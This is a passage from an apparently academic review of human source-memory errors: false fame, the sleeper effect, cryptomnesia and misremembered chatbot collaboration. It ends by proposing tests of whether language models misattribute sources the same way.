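Some studies of frontal patients, including one by Thaiss and Petrides in 2003, haven't found the expected source problem. *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* points out that the pattern depends on what the source is, such as a place or a moment in a sequence. Hirst and Volpe reported patients with poor memory for order but good frontal scores. Schacter doubts this report because both groups recognised nearly all the public events, which could hide a difference in item memory, and because the patients sometimes did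 worse than chance on the order of events. The link with the frontal lobes is therefore well supported as a tendency across patients, but it isn't firm enough to predict what a particular patient will remember.

### When a name feels familiar

An experiment by Huppert and Piercy, which Schacter also reviews, suggests that people who have lost the source of a memory judge by how strong the memory feels. They showed pictures to Korsakoff patients on two days, some once and some three times, and then asked whether each picture had appeared "today" or "yesterday". The patients said "today" for 36% of the pictures shown once that day and for 36% of those shown three times the day before. Healthy people said it for 68% and 9%. To the patients, three showings the day before seem to have felt like one showing that day. Weak memory in general might have explained this, but in later work healthy people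 judged the day better than Korsakoff patients even after a long delay.

Healthy people make a similar mistake about fame. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko (1989) had people read a list of made-up names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The participants then judged which names were famous in a test that mixed the old made-up names with new ones and the names of minor celebrities. The experimenters told them that nobody on the first list was famous, so anyone who remembered reading a name there could rule it out. People tested immediately did so, but people tested a day later were more likely to call an old made-up name famous than a new one.

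The instruction makes this experiment informative because remembering the list would push people towards "not famous", while a vague sense of having met the name would push them towards "famous". Overnight, memory of the list faded faster than the familiarity, so people became more likely to call the names famous. In a companion study, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley got the same result without a long delay by giving people a second task while they read the names, since divided attention weakens source memory.

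People in these experiments could mistake Weisdorf for someone famous by drawing a reasonable conclusion from the familiarity of his name, without misremembering that they had read about him in a newspaper. The error should then shrink when people consider why the name is familiar. Multhaup found this in 1995 with older adults, who are more prone to false fame than the young. When they had to say whether each name was famous, came from the list or was new, they largely stopped making the mistake. Some information about the list must still have been available to them, but they hadn't used it when asked only whether a name was famous.

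People who see an event and then read misleading questions about it often remember things from the questions as part of the event. Asking them about the source also helps them avoid this error. Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal (1998), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory*, attribute most of these errors to confusion over the source. They cite an experiment by Dodson and Johnson in which asking students where each item came from made them less likely to claim they had seen a picture of something they had only read about.

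The remedy does not always work. With word lists like the one that makes people remember "needle", students claimed to have heard the missing word more than 70% of the time in some conditions. Asking them to examine their memories closely did not reduce this error when they had heard all the related words together. Mather and her colleagues also had different speakers read different lists. Students were willing to name a speaker for most of the words they falsely recognised, even though no speaker had said them, and they chose the speaker of the related words more often than chance would predict.

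### Learning facts, and errors, from stories

Fiction mixes true and false information, and readers usually know this. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, gave students short stories in which characters mentioned facts about the world. Depending on the version, a character might correctly call the instrument sailors use to navigate by the stars a sextant, or wrongly call it a compass. The students then took a general-knowledge test.

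Students who had read a story containing an answer, right or wrong, were more likely to give that answer on the test. They could often tell that a story had contained it, but they also tended to say they had known it before the experiment, even when it was wrong. Some may have already held the mistaken belief, but that can't account for most cases, because students who had not read the misleading version gave the same wrong answer much less often.

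Unlike the patients with source amnesia, who lost the recent source, the students remembered it but added an earlier one that didn't exist. The students' error may be more harmful in practice, because a person who thinks "I already knew that, and the story agreed" seems to have two sources for a mistake that came from one.

In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the warning did little to stop readers from picking them up. Readers picked up fewer errors, but still some, when they were asked to check each sentence for errors as they read.

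Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory of Fictional Information* that source monitoring is only one of the ways people keep fact and fiction apart, which may help explain why knowing that something came from a story doesn't protect them better. People can also reason about the content, for example by recognising that unicorns don't exist whatever the source, or directly associate the memory with the idea of fiction. The clarity and imagery of a memory help little, since they were much the same in experiments that gave people similar stories labelled as fact or as fiction.

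Gander and colleagues also treat a novel as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which can be fact or fiction. A made-up plot can involve a real president and real geography. Even a reader with perfect source memory can't tell whether a claim about sextants is true just from knowing that it came from a novel, and distrusting everything in the novel would mean throwing away much accurate information. Learning false claims from fiction is therefore partly a failure of source memory and partly a failure to decide what the source implies about a particular claim.

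### The sleeper effect

A source can also lose its influence while people still remember it. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. One article, about atomic submarines, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the articles with trusted sources had changed more minds. Four weeks later that advantage had gone, because agreement had fallen among students given trusted sources and risen among the others.

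The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted message. The usual explanation is that the message and the reason to doubt it influence readers separately, and the doubt fades faster. Suppose a leaflet's arguments move a reader four points towards its view, and learning that a tobacco company paid for it moves her three points back, leaving her one point more favourable than before she read it. A month later, the arguments are worth 2.5 points and the doubt only half a point, so she is two points more favourable than before she read it, although she has read nothing new.

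A reader may still be able to say who paid for a leaflet after that knowledge has stopped affecting her opinion. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the speaker when they asked for opinions three weeks after a talk, and the trusted speaker was again more persuasive than the distrusted one. People still remembered the source, but it no longer affected their opinions unless something brought it to mind. This resembles false fame, where asking people about the source also leads them to recover information they weren't using.

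Researchers doubted for decades whether the sleeper effect was real, partly because the name covers two different results. In the weaker one, agreement with a trusted source falls more than agreement with a distrusted source, so the gap narrows. Ordinary forgetting can produce that. In the stronger one, agreement with the distrusted message rises, as it does for the reader of the leaflet. Gillig and Greenwald's 1974 paper, "Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?", reported a series of experiments that found no such rise.

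Pratkanis, Greenwald and two colleagues renewed support for the sleeper effect in 1988. They found a reliable rise in persuasion over time when people read the message first and only then learned why they should distrust it. The order matters because a reader who is suspicious from the start may dismiss the arguments as she reads, leaving little to persuade her later.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found a small average rise in persuasion in their meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. The rise was larger when the arguments were strong and the reason to doubt them had a strong initial effect, when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. The separate-influences account predicts roughly these conditions, so they support it better than the average does. They also suggest that the effect is uncommon outside the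 laboratory, where people often see who is speaking before they hear what is said.

### Was the author a person or an AI?

People tend to trust a text less when they believe an AI wrote it. That distrust can influence them later only if they remember who or what wrote the text. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people store this information without being asked.

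The researchers recruited 101 German speakers online and asked them to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content (chatbots such as ChatGPT) and three with human-written content (such as Wikipedia). They then saw 84 trivia statements, such as "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts", each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which site, if any, each had come from.

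Wrong answers can show what people still remember about a source. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that an AI wrote it will choose among the three AI sites, so if they are wrong, they will name another AI site rather than Wikipedia. Someone who remembers neither and guesses evenly among the six sites will name a site of the right kind in about 40% of their errors, because two of the five incorrect sites are of that kind. Memory for the kind of author would raise that share above 40%.

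Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial model to separate memory for the kind of author, AI or human, from guessing. Participants recognized the statements well, with an estimate of 0.79. The estimate for remembering the kind of author was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human sites. Only the estimate for human sites was reliably above zero, and memory at that level would raise the share of errors in which participants chose a wrong site of the right kind from about 40% to about 45%. Participants who had to guess chose an AI site 51% of the time.

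These results don't establish that people ignore whether an AI wrote something, because memory for the individual websites was almost absent too, at 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. As Metzger and colleagues note, participants may not have paid attention to the sources, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about AI authorship in particular. The statements were also trivia that most people could neither confirm nor reject, and they had no practical consequences for the participants. A reader looking up a drug dose might pay more attention to the author. Metzger and colleagues plan a second study in the United States that makes the sources more prominent, which should help to show whether people disregard AI authorship in particular or websites in general.

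## Experiments on cryptomnesia

In most of the experiments described so far, people tried to remember what someone else had told or shown them. To study cryptomnesia, researchers need to have people produce ideas and hear other people's, and record who said what. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the standard procedure for this in 1989.

### Brown and Murphy's procedure

The procedure has three stages. First, the members of a group take turns answering a prompt, such as "name a four-footed animal". Then, in the recall-own task, each person tries to recall only their own answers. Finally, in the generate-new task, each person tries to think of answers that nobody gave in the first stage.

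Suppose Ana said "horse" and Ben said "otter". Ben makes a recall-own error if he lists "horse" among his own answers, and a generate-new error if he offers "horse" as an animal nobody has mentioned. Offering "otter" as new would also be a generate-new error, even though it was his own earlier answer.

According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), Brown and Murphy's participants mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9% of cases. Later versions of the procedure have often produced more errors. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) asked groups of four students for unusual uses of a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. A week later, about 16% of the ideas that students recalled as their own were someone else's, counting only ideas they had not worked on in the meantime. Each student then offered 16 ideas as new, of which about three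 were old. When other students suggested improvements to their university and city, the error rate for recalled ideas was 27%, and about two of the 16 ideas each student offered as new were old.

Some of these matches would occur even if people had no memory of the first stage. "Horse" is one of the first animals most people think of, so Ben might have offered it as new even if he had been out of the room when Ana said it. Researchers therefore need a chance baseline, an estimate of how often people would give each other's answers without having heard them. Brown and Murphy found errors above chance in both tasks. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) reports that many later experiments had the same result.

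Another problem with the recall-own task is that people might knowingly write down somebody else's answer to fill a space. Brown and Murphy made people recall as many answers as they had originally given, so someone who had given four and remembered three still had to write down a fourth. Perfect and Stark told their students not to guess and let them leave blanks, and Hollins and colleagues let people report as many or as few answers as they liked. People still gave others' answers as their own, so the pressure to fill every space can't explain all of the errors.

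### Taking an old idea for new, or for one's own

Ben's two possible errors involve different failures of memory. If he offers "horse" as new (a generate-new error), he has failed to recognise it as something he heard earlier, which the multinomial model treats as a failure to detect an old item. If he lists it as his own answer (a recall-own error), he has usually detected that it came up in the session but forgotten or misjudged who said it.

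Richard Marsh and Gordon Bower proposed in 1993 that both errors could come from one quantity, the strength of a memory. On average, a person's own answers are strongest, other people's answers are weaker, and answers that nobody gave are weakest. A person treats an answer as old if its strength passes a lower threshold, and as their own if it also passes a higher one. The strength of Ben's memory of "horse" would normally fall between the two thresholds, so he would credit the answer to somebody else. If the memory happened to be unusually strong, he would claim the answer as his own, and if it was unusually weak, he would offer it as new.

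Marsh and Landau tested this in 1995 by measuring how quickly people decided whether a string of letters was a word, since people respond faster to words that are more active in memory. The results matched the model's predictions. Participants responded faster to words they had produced than to words they had heard, and faster to words they later plagiarised than to those they did not. Among the plagiarised words, they responded faster to the ones they claimed as their own than to the ones they offered as new.

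But the two errors also respond to different influences. In a 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, people solved problems with a partner who claimed to be an expert in one of the topics. The partner was working for the experimenters and offered the same ideas whether posing as an expert or not. The claim of expertise affected how often people reused the partner's ideas as new, but not how often they recalled those ideas as their own. Asking people to improve some of the ideas affected only how often they recalled them as their own. This is a double dissociation, which is hard to find in patients, and a single strength would not produce it without further assumptions.

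### What changes the error rates

In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a computer partner to find words in letter puzzles. The participants then recalled the words they had found and looked for new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, even though their partner was not human. One possible reason is that everyone searches the same letters in the same way, so a word the computer found leaves much the same memory as a word the participant found. Participants may also have found some of the computer's words again independently, because each puzzle contains a limited number of words.

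Delay also increases the errors, as Brown and Halliday showed in 1991. Hollins and colleagues measured this in pairs of students who each gave eight examples of eight categories, such as fruit and kitchen utensils. After a day, 5.7% of the answers that students recalled as their own had come from their partner. After a week, 13.4% had.

A delay could do this by bringing more of the partner's answers to mind, or by making people worse at rejecting the ones that come to mind. To find out which, Hollins and colleagues asked a new group to write down everything that occurred to them while they tried to recall their own answers. The participants put the answers they believed were theirs in one column and everything else in another.

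After a day, people wrote down an average of 35 of their partner's answers and claimed fewer than three of them as their own. After a week, they wrote down only 29 but claimed more than eight, so the share they wrongly claimed rose from about 8% to 29%. The delay mainly damaged people's ability to tell their own answers from their partner's.

These columns are also evidence against the strength model. After a day, people claimed about 17% of the completely new answers that occurred to them, twice the rate for their partner's answers. If they had judged by strength alone, they should have claimed their partner's answers more often than the new ones, because their partner's were stronger. They must have had other information, perhaps a memory of the partner speaking, that helped them reject those answers.

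This fits the source monitoring framework. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, concludes that this framework is the most plausible account of cryptomnesia. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini varied the similarity of the sources, distraction and the setting in which people recalled their ideas. As the framework predicts, each affected how often people claimed someone else's responses as their own.

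A later series, *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism*, found more source errors when the two partners were of the same sex. But this difference disappeared when people recalled their own and their partner's ideas at the same time. Having to sort every idea by source may have made them use details they would otherwise have ignored.

Telling people to think about the source can also help. In 1997 Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people who were brainstorming presented fewer old ideas as new when they were instructed to consider where each idea had come from. Some of them could evidently have recognised the ideas as old but had not checked, like the people who stopped calling made-up names famous once they were asked where they had come across the names. So a generate-new error doesn't always mean the person has lost the memory. Thinking up ideas is demanding, and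 people may not stop to check whether they have heard each one before.

### Improving someone else's idea

Outside the laboratory, people usually think about an idea, change it and try to make it work before they repeat it. To study this, Stark, Perfect and Newstead, in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure. After the group had produced its ideas, participants imagined and rated some of them, suggested improvements to others, and simply heard others again.

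Perfect and Stark review a series of experiments in which improving an idea made people much more likely to claim it later as their own, while imagining it did not. People who had improved ideas once plagiarised up to three times as many of them as usual, and people who had improved them twice plagiarised up to 13 times as many. A longer delay increased the effect.

Perfect and Stark ran two experiments to test whether people who improve someone else's idea later claim it because they have adapted it to their own lives. Someone improving the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might picture the brick painted to match their own hall, and later take that detail as a sign that the idea was theirs. So the students improved some ideas for their own use and others for use by a person over 65. The table shows what share of the ideas they recalled as their own had come from somebody else.

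| What students did with the ideas | Unusual uses for objects | University and student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for themselves | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

It made no difference whom the improvements were for, which rules out the doorstop explanation. The percentages also understate the effect of improving ideas, because it helped students remember their own ideas as well. In the first experiment, each student heard 12 ideas from other people in each condition. On average, students claimed as their own 0.26 of the 12 ideas they had done nothing with and 1.37 of the 12 they had improved for themselves. The second figure is about five times the first, but it is still only about one idea in nine.

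Earlier experiments had ruled out some other explanations. The extra detail in improved ideas did not explain the effect, because people who imagined ideas that someone else had already improved did not claim more of them. The perceived quality of the ideas did not explain it either. When Perfect and Stark gave people fake ratings from a panel of judges, the number of improvements, not the ratings, predicted how many ideas people claimed as their own. Stronger memory can't be the explanation, because imagining an idea helped people recall their own ideas about as much as improving it did.

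The remaining explanation is the mental work itself, since improving an idea takes much the same thinking as inventing one. People treat traces of that thinking as a sign that an idea was theirs. This usually works, but it misleads them when they have worked on someone else's idea. Imagining an idea leaves mostly mental images, which are easier to tell apart from traces of inventing.

The instructions asked for ideas from the first session, before anyone had improved anything, so claiming an improved idea was a mistake even if the idea had become partly the improver's. The effect also persisted when Stark and her colleagues offered people money to avoid plagiarism, and when Stark and Perfect had people judge the source of each idea explicitly. Thinking about the source reduces some cryptomnesia, but it helps less when the details people consult are misleading.

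Even effort unrelated to an idea can lead people to claim it as their own. In *The Eureka Error* (2007), Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. People claimed more of their partner's solutions when they had squeezed hard during the problem and relaxed as the answer appeared. The change in effort seems to have felt like solving the anagram. People made the error less often when they paid attention to the actual source of the effort.

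### Giving ideas away

These experiments might seem to show that people take credit for themselves, and the psychologists Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini jokingly called the error "kleptomnesia". Other research provides good evidence of self-centred memory. When Ross and Sicoly asked people how much they had contributed to shared work, such as a couple's housework, the partners' claims often added up to more than 100%.

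However, Brown and Murphy's procedure can't detect people crediting their own ideas to others, only people claiming others' ideas, because participants only try to recall their own. Hollins and colleagues tested people in pairs, so that each person produced half of the answers, and added a task in which people tried to recall their partner's answers and avoid their own.

| Experiment and delay | Partner's answers among those recalled as own | Own answers among those recalled as partner's |
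|---|---|---|
| Words from two letters, 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Categories, 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Categories, 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% |
| Own and partner's recalled together, 1 day | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Own and partner's recalled together, 1 week | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| Everything that came to mind, 1 day | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| Everything that came to mind, 1 week | 16.0% | 23.7% |

People gave one list of answers as their own and another as their partner's. In every comparison, their own answers made up a larger share of the second list than their partner's answers did of the first. We would expect the reverse if cryptomnesia were a form of theft.

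People remember their own ideas better than a partner's, so more of their own come to mind whichever list they are trying to write. This, rather than generosity, leads them to credit some of their own ideas to the partner. In the first experiment, students correctly recalled 10.5 of their own words and only about five of their partner's, so a few misplaced words make up a larger share of the partner's list.

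Hollins and colleagues also broke down the errors by who had originally produced the word. Of the student's own words that appeared on either list, 11% were on the wrong one, compared with 17% of the partner's. This difference was not reliable, nor was a similar one when people recalled both sources together. People therefore seem to confuse the two sources in both directions, with no clear bias towards themselves.

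People seem biased toward attributing ideas that nobody produced to someone else. In the categories experiment, people trying to recall their partner's answers after a day included an average of 2.8 that nobody had given, compared with 0.75 for people recalling their own. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. If an answer seems familiar but I can't remember thinking of it, I may conclude that you said it. That is a sensible inference, since people usually remember their own ideas better.

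Marsh, Landau and Hicks had also found that people who were shown each idea and asked whose it was credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's. But those participants had worked in groups, and in a group of four an idea of unknown origin has a three-in-four chance of being someone else's, so guesses would favour the others. People credited relatively fewer of their own ideas to others in the experiments where they had contributed a larger share. Hollins and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because participants worked in pairs, where such guesses would favour neither person.

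People also mistake others' actions for their own when there is little credit to gain. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people later claimed to have performed actions they had only watched. One proposed explanation is that watching an action prompts the brain to simulate it, which leaves a memory similar to that of performing it.

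The direction of the errors can depend on what people do with an idea. Perfect, Field and Jones asked people to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. For ideas they had left alone, people more often credited their own to their partner than claimed their partner's as their own. The pattern reversed for ideas they had improved. Many people now ask a chatbot for ideas and then develop them, so they might be especially likely to claim the chatbot's ideas as their own.

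### Remembering work done with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember which ideas and sentences they produced with a chatbot. They published their plan in advance and analysed the answers of 184 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant gave five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea.

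Participants worked alone on about half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and used a chatbot for the rest. The researchers combined these so that some of the chatbot's ideas went with the person's own sentences, and some of the person's ideas went with the chatbot's sentences. When participants used the chatbot for ideas, they could only paste its words and delete parts of them, so what they entered came from the chatbot.

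About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the study would test their memory of the earlier session.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
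|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot had supplied an idea and the person had written the sentence, people correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Across both kinds of sentence, they claimed roughly four in ten of the chatbot's ideas as their own and credited the chatbot with roughly two in ten of theirs. Hollins and colleagues also counted errors by who had produced the idea, and found no clear bias in pairs of people. We would expect a bias towards oneself in the chatbot experiment if explaining an idea affects memory for its source in the same way as improving it.

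Another possible explanation is that when a sentence sounded like them, people concluded that the idea was theirs too. The test showed them the sentence but not the original short idea, and 58% mentioned using the writing style to judge the source. Judging by style would also explain why people credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. The elaboration effect doesn't obviously predict that error, so people were probably using the sentence at least some of the time. A test that showed only the ideas would help to separate the two explanations.

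Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial model to estimate that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on, and remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they had to guess the source, they were somewhat inclined to credit themselves with ideas (they chose the chatbot for 43%) and the chatbot with sentences (they chose it for 60%).

These estimates confirm that source memory was weak, but each one averages over work done alone and work done with the chatbot, so we can't tell from them whether using the chatbot weakened people's memory or changed how they guessed. The average guessing rate doesn't explain the worst result either. Someone who remembered nothing about the source and guessed "chatbot" 43% of the time would be right about 43% of the chatbot's ideas, but people were right about only 38% when they had written the sentence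 themselves. Something about those items must have misled them, perhaps a memory of their own effort or the sound of their own sentence.

The experiment shows that people remembered the source of ideas much more clearly after working alone than after sharing the work with a chatbot, at least when tested a week later without a record of the conversation. It does not show that chatbots are worse for source memory than human collaborators, because nobody worked with another person. People who had developed a colleague's ideas might have made just as many mistakes.

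People had little sense of how often they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 when they had done everything alone and 80 when they had written a sentence for the chatbot's idea, although accuracy was 55 percentage points lower in the second condition. In the mixed conditions, confidence did not predict whether an answer about the idea was right. Some journals and courts ask people to declare which parts of a document they produced with AI, sometimes long after they wrote it. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing software record what the chatbot contributed, so that people don't have to rely on memory.

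## What the human findings would predict for language models

Researchers have compared language models with forgetful or confabulating patients since at least 2023, mostly because the errors look alike. A stricter test is whether the conditions that affect human errors also affect model errors. If they do, the human findings could help predict when models will make these errors.

### Clinical names for model errors

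Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to calling a model's made-up statements hallucinations. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a model has no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing false details without recognising them as false, as some patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome do. They argue only from how well the metaphor fits and offer no data. Because confabulation often accompanies damage to the right half of the brain, they compare a model to an unsupervised left half, and a person who checks its output to the missing right half. Checking the output is good advice whether or not this comparison holds.

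Berberette and colleagues borrowed six terms from psychology, including source amnesia. Their main example of source amnesia is the invented article about detritivores, from a single chat with Llama-2. The chat shows that a model can attach a false source to its own answer, but not that the model had lost the true one, because many pages describe detritivores and there may have been no single source to lose. They also imagine a model that mixes fiction into a medical answer because it can't tell novels from medical literature, but give no actual case. One remedy they suggest is building something like human source monitoring into models, which could work only if the models had source information to monitor.

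Borrowed vocabulary can hide disagreements, as when two groups took the clinical term "confabulation" and gave it nearly opposite meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that changes for irrelevant reasons. For example, a model asked repeatedly what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident answers that stay wrong however the question is phrased. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can sometimes answer correctly.

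In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues are more cautious. They say that people and language models show similar observable behaviour, such as filling gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They identify leading questions as one condition that affects both. Witnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other, and a model is more likely to answer falsely when the prompt assumes something false.

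Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a memory test from 1975. The model received words to memorise, each paired with a related word or a rhyme, and then had to recall them using new related words and rhymes as cues. Of the words first paired with a related word, it recalled 49% when the cue was a related word and 11% when the cue was a rhyme, whereas people had recalled 52% and 45%. It often answered with a word that was strongly associated with the cue but not on the list. Chauvet concludes that models keep little information about where content came from. However, the test did not measure memory for sources, and a simpler explanation for the low rhyme score is that the model handles rhymes poorly, since a model that Chauvet first asked to supply the rhymes got them wrong.

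The closest published comparison with cryptomnesia is probably *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), which describes "automated plagiarism", a misattribution that arises from how models generate text, whatever the researcher using them intends. It cites evidence that models reproduce training text word for word, but only predicts that they do the same with ideas. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose giving people and models parallel tasks designed to provoke confabulation, but have published only the plan.

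### Six predictions

The human results suggest six predictions that such parallel tasks could test.

1. *Models should get facts right more often than sources.* Schacter's patients, and students tested after a week, often recalled a fact but credited the wrong person. Many of a model's correct answers should likewise come with a wrong source. A raw gap between the two scores proves little, because picking one article out of millions is harder than answering most questions. A fair test would offer, say, four possible answers and four possible sources.

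2. *A model with weak source information should name a plausible source.* Students who had forgotten where they saw a toothbrush tended to say the bathroom. A model should tend to credit a heart study to a famous cardiology journal, which would make it look accurate when the true source is typical and inaccurate when it isn't. Researchers need facts from unexpected sources to tell memory from guessing.

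3. *Models should confuse similar sources more often.* People mix up speakers who resemble each other, and Zindulka and colleagues note that producing material oneself can even harm source memory when it closely resembles other people's. A model should confuse two papers from the same laboratory more often than a paper and a forum post. It should also mistake a user's sentence for its own more often when the two share a style.

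4. *Emphasising the source should help, either during learning or at the test.* Divided attention weakens people's source memory, while asking where they met a name reduces false fame. A model's mind doesn't wander during training, so the nearest equivalent is training text in which knowing the source helps to predict what comes next. At the test, a prompt could ask the model to consider each possible source before it answers.

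5. *Reworking content should loosen its tie to the source.* Students claimed about five times as many of other people's ideas after improving them. A model that has rewritten a user's suggestion should be more likely to claim it than one that has only repeated it. Facts that a model has met in many different wordings should also be harder for it to trace to any one document.

6. *Confidence should be a poor guide to source accuracy.* People who had worked with a chatbot were almost as confident about the sources they got wrong as about the ones they got right. A model may therefore express similar confidence in real and mistaken citations, even if its confidence in the facts themselves is informative.

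We would learn little if some of these predictions came true, because almost any system with incomplete records would do better on facts than on sources, and would do best by guessing the most likely source. The prediction about reworking is more informative because the human error has a specific explanation, which is that improving an idea leaves traces of the same mental work as inventing it. If models also claimed credit for ideas they had improved, but not for those they had only expanded on or repeated, it would be hard to explain that by missing information alone.

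### Three explanations for a wrong source

A model may give the right date for a bridge but name the wrong book as the source. It may have no information about the true source, it may have the information but not use it, or it may use it and draw the wrong conclusion. These roughly match the failures of storage, retrieval and judgement that psychologists distinguish in people, and they need different remedies.

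| Explanation | Example in people | Evidence that would favour it in a model | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | Someone paid no attention to who was speaking | No question or internal measurement recovers the source | Train the model differently, or let it search |
| Stored but not used | Someone recognises a made-up name from the list only when asked where it came from | Measurements recover the source, but altering that information doesn't change the report | Ask differently, or train the model to report sources |
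| Used and misjudged | Someone takes the effort of improving an idea as a sign of having invented it | Altering the information changes the report, which is still often wrong | Make the sources more distinct, or correct the way the model weighs the evidence |

Kim and colleagues look for stored knowledge by repeating questions that a model has confidently answered wrong. They reword each question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produces the right answer, they count the knowledge as accessible. The classifications became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, but another paraphrase can still reveal knowledge that the others missed, so the test gives an upper limit on how much is inaccessible. When every version fails, the test can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but can't retrieve it.

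This test was designed for facts and would need changing for sources. If a model guesses at random between two sources, it has a 99.9% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries, so one correct answer would not show that it knows the source. Researchers would have to compare the share of correct answers with the share expected from guessing, as psychologists do with people.

With an open model, researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify a text's source from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing the text. But a probe that recovers "cardiology journal" may only be detecting that the text is about hearts. Its success shows that the model stored source information only if the sources are unrelated to the content. Researchers can then alter the information the probe found and see whether the model's source report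 changes, to distinguish information the model doesn't use from information it uses but misjudges.

When a model misattributes something from a training document, the simplest explanation is that it never stored the source. That is much less plausible for something in the prompt, which the model can still use when it answers, though it may have processed part of the prompt badly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* allows for this by having a model first copy each word that the experimenters supply, so that a failure to copy the word can be separated from a mistake about who supplied it.

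### Why the analogy might fail

A person with source amnesia has lost the memory of an episode or can't retrieve it, whereas a model has only weights that many documents changed during training. de Boer and colleagues argue that a model's "memory gaps" reflect limits in its training data or weights, not missing traces of episodes. The source monitoring framework explains human errors by what people recall of an episode. If a model has no episodes to recall, its errors would need a different explanation, even if they were identical to human ones.

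On this view, the right human comparison for training documents is a healthy adult who can't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, rather than a patient. The objection is weaker for a conversation, because the prompt is a record of particular events in order. It also doesn't rule out all source knowledge from training, because a model can learn which paper a claim comes from as it would any other fact.

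Ordinary training also does little to reward a model for learning where a fact came from. Knowing which website a sentence about a bridge is on rarely helps to predict the "1874" in it, and the site's name may not appear in the text. People have more reason to remember who told them something, because it helps them decide what to believe. A gap between facts and sources in models might therefore reflect only their training, not a limit they share with people. Scientific papers are a partial exception because they put claims next to citations, so models should do better at attributing findings that other papers cite often. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training a model on text that does reward source knowledge and measuring how much of the gap remains.

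Finally, a model may talk about its sources the way people do. A person who writes "I read it in a magazine" may be describing a real event, but a model can produce the sentence simply because it is common in its training text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced a related kind of self-description, statements about being conscious, through the training of two families of small open models. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text used in the first phase of training but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used to turn the models into assistants.

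Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence for what it claims only if it refers to the system producing it and depends on the state it describes. Claims and denials that developers have trained into a model both fail this standard. The same reasoning applies to reports about sources. "I know this from my training data" sounds more honest than "I read it in *Nature*", but developers may have trained the model to write it whatever the answer was based on. The study shows how such sentences can arise, but it did not concern source reports and its models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so it cannot establish how often they arise in large commercial models.

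A model that makes the errors the human findings predict may only be copying mistakes in its training text. That text contains many quotations that people have wrongly credited to Einstein, usually with complete confidence. A model could learn to repeat such errors even if nothing in it works like human memory. Experiments with invented facts and sources guard against this best, because nobody has yet written anything mistaken about them.

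### Could an outside observer do as well?

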